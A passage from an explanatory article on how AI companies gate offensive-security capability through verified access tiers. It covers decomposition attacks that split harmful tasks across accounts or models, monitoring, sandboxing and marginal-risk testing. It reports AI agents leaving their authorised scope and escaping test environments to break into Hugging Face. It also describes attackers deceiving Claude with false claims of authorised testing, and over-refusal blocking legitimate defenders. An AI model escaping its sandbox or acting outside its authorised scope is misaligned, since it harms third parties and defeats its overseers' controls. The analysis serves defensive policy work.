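| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic for access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also checks government ID, along with signals such as the state of the applicant's device, according to the trade site Biometric Update. The higher tiers have further requirements. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

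The rules have become stricter since October. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that only selected Daybreak Red customers got it at first, and that their software has to connect from approved networks by default. By the end of the month, OpenAI required separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. It also offered reduced refusals on its newer general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only through Daybreak Red, although Blue still provided them on some earlier models.

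The tiers greatly affect what users can do. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking exercises, five times each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt when the user had no special access. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34. OpenAI ran a similar test with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

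The companies ran these tests themselves, and the results are for attackers who ask directly. An attacker who splits the task would ask for things that ordinary programmers need, and Anthropic lets users review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without approval. Verified access therefore stops a decomposition attack only if it restricts at least one piece the attacker needs. The provider could restrict an everyday request, but would then have to vet every student and engineer who wants to make it.

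Approved accounts are also more useful to thieves. In Anthropic's test, taking over a Red Team account would have raised an attacker's successful runs from none to 34 out of 50. Both companies have therefore tightened their login rules. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to use a hardware security key, a physical device that must be present at login. Anthropic makes organisations replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it no longer accepts long-lived keys in Defense Access. The API key rules address the theft of keys seen in the 2026 cases, but only for members of the scheme. OpenAI also forbids members to resell access or pass other people's requests through their accounts, because vetting a company gives the provider no information about outsiders who use its account.

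Vetting also gives a monitor a much smaller population to watch. Anthropic generally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 5,000 members in a month, staff would have 50 cases to read, compared with a million at the same error rate among 100 million users. Within an approved organisation, though, up to 75 people may share one approval, and an insider's requests can look like part of the team's normal work.

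### Limiting what the pieces can do

When a task is split into separate actions, a provider or customer can let an agent carry out some of them but stop others from reaching a real system. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run agents without access to the open internet or sensitive live systems, and to specify which systems and actions they have authorised. It also encourages them to use automatic review of an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. These measures require extra setup, and some legitimate tests cannot be done in isolation because they concern live systems.

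Many of these controls depend on the customer being honest. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators told Claude that they were conducting authorised security tests. If the software had required a list of authorised targets, they could have entered their victims. Such a list restrains a dishonest user only if someone else confirms that the targets' owners have agreed.

The published evidence mostly concerns agents that misbehave without a user prompting them to. Riley reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a hard assignment in an environment with other services that were deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counted as leaving the authorised scope. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. GPT-6 Cyber did so in no runs when given the instructions. However, the user in this test was not trying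 to misuse the model. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

A sandbox can't stop a user from copying a text answer and using it elsewhere, but the provider can control who receives the answer. Under one arrangement that Anthropic permits, a security firm's staff use Claude on behalf of a client. The client gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never writes a prompt or reads the model's raw output. A client who wanted the harmless-looking parts of a harmful task would have to hide his purpose from people who know what the job is for. This protection requires skilled labour and depends on the staff's judgement, so it suits expensive consulting much better than a chatbot.

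### Screening by suppliers

Some harmful tasks also need physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, commonly compare orders with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks happen after the attacker has combined the separate answers, so it doesn't matter how many accounts or models he used. They can also stop someone who learned everything from books.

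But buyers can split orders too. If someone orders one part from each of three suppliers, each order may look harmless. Each supplier could lower its threshold for suspicion, but it would then delay or refuse more orders from ordinary laboratories. The suppliers could compare their orders, but customers often want to keep their research confidential, and a buyer could still use a supplier that doesn't take part. The same problem arises when someone splits a request to a language model across unlinked accounts.

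It is hard to measure how well screening detects split orders, because a supplier that has never noticed one doesn't know whether it received none or missed them all. Screening also offers no protection when the harm needs no materials, as with malicious software or data theft.

### Pieces from different companies

An attacker can get A from OpenAI and B from Anthropic, then produce C with a model on his own computer. Each company has a record of just the piece it supplied, and only the attacker has a record of C. Even if both companies had checked his passport, neither would know what the other had given him.

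Companies can tell one another about attackers they have caught. For example, Anthropic published technical traces from several of its 2026 cases that others can look for in their own logs. This is useful after an attack, but in a well-executed decomposition attack the company that supplied A has nothing to report, because the request was acceptable. To find the attack, companies would have to compare records of permitted requests and identify users by a common identifier, and they would still have no record of C. Competitors would also be exchanging innocent customers' questions, which would reduce privacy more than linking conversations within one service.

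A developer that tests only its own model before release has the same blind spot. Experiments that combine models have shown that two can complete a task that neither would complete alone. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the models already available to attackers, $m$ the new one, and $r$ the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with a given collection. The increase in risk is

$$r(\mathcal{M} \cup \{m\}) - r(\mathcal{M}).$$

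A test of the new model alone measures $r(\{m\})$ instead. Suppose a task requires A, B and C, and existing models supply only A and B. A new model that supplies C but refuses the complete task scores zero when tested alone, yet it raises the attacker's success rate on that task from zero to 100%.

In principle, the developer needs to test each task only twice, once with everything already available and once with the new model added. Testing every combination of models is unnecessary because an attacker with more models can always ignore some of them. Each test should allow many requests, in separate conversations, with retries. It is harder to find an attack strategy good enough to use the whole collection, and a weak one would make the difference between the two tests look too small.

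The result also depends on which company releases its model first. Suppose a company releases a model that supplies A and B when no other model supplies C. Its test shows no increase, so the company concludes that the release is safe. If a second company later releases a model that supplies C, its test will show the whole increase as coming from that model, although the attack needs both models. This is one reason to keep testing after release, as Jones and colleagues recommend.

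### Who loses access

These controls already hinder legitimate security researchers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates on leading models. Independent researchers can be approved for Daybreak Blue, but in OpenAI's test this access raised the completion rate for advanced requests by only half a percentage point. Most individuals, however skilled, cannot join the tiers that would help more.

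Small firms face extra obstacles to getting Red Team Access from Anthropic. A testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must show, among other things, that it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. It also expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work by those it approves.

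Some researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA. The strength of this objection depends on the task. Where a downloadable model can do the work alone, as GLM-5 could on most of the Cybench exercises, withholding a hosted model hinders defenders without stopping attackers. The restriction does hinder attackers on tasks that no downloadable model can do.

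Someone investigating spyware used by their own government may have good reason not to give an AI company their passport or let it keep their questions. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could reduce this conflict between identity checks and anonymity. In one possible design, an independent body checks a person's documents once and issues a digital credential, which lets the AI company recognise that three accounts have the same owner without learning the owner's name. The company would still hold all of that person's requests in one history, however, and the questions themselves might reveal who they are.

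### If the pieces are already public

A more basic objection is that these controls protect very little when A, B and C are all in textbooks. An attacker who is refused C can look it up, so the model's answer would have given them no uplift, and the identity checks burden everyone without any benefit.

This is right for some pieces, such as the answer about fireworks in the Las Vegas case. But public information can still be hard to find or to adapt to a particular purpose, such as turning a published description of a method into a working program for the attacker's target. In the BSD experiment, GPT-5's answers helped the small Qwen model far more than Qwen's own answers did.

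That comparison doesn't settle the objection, because a person with a library is a different baseline from a small model working alone. Sun and colleagues count a task if the attacker's own model cannot complete it without the service, which also leaves open what the attacker could find by searching. A fairer test would measure how much the restricted model adds for an attacker who already has a search engine, enough time and the best downloadable model.

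Public availability also reduces the harm that refusals do. If an attacker can easily use a textbook instead of the model, a student often can too, and loses some convenience when the model refuses C. The hardest decisions are about pieces that are difficult to get elsewhere and that many people need for innocent reasons, because refusing those stops more attacks but also harms honest users the most.
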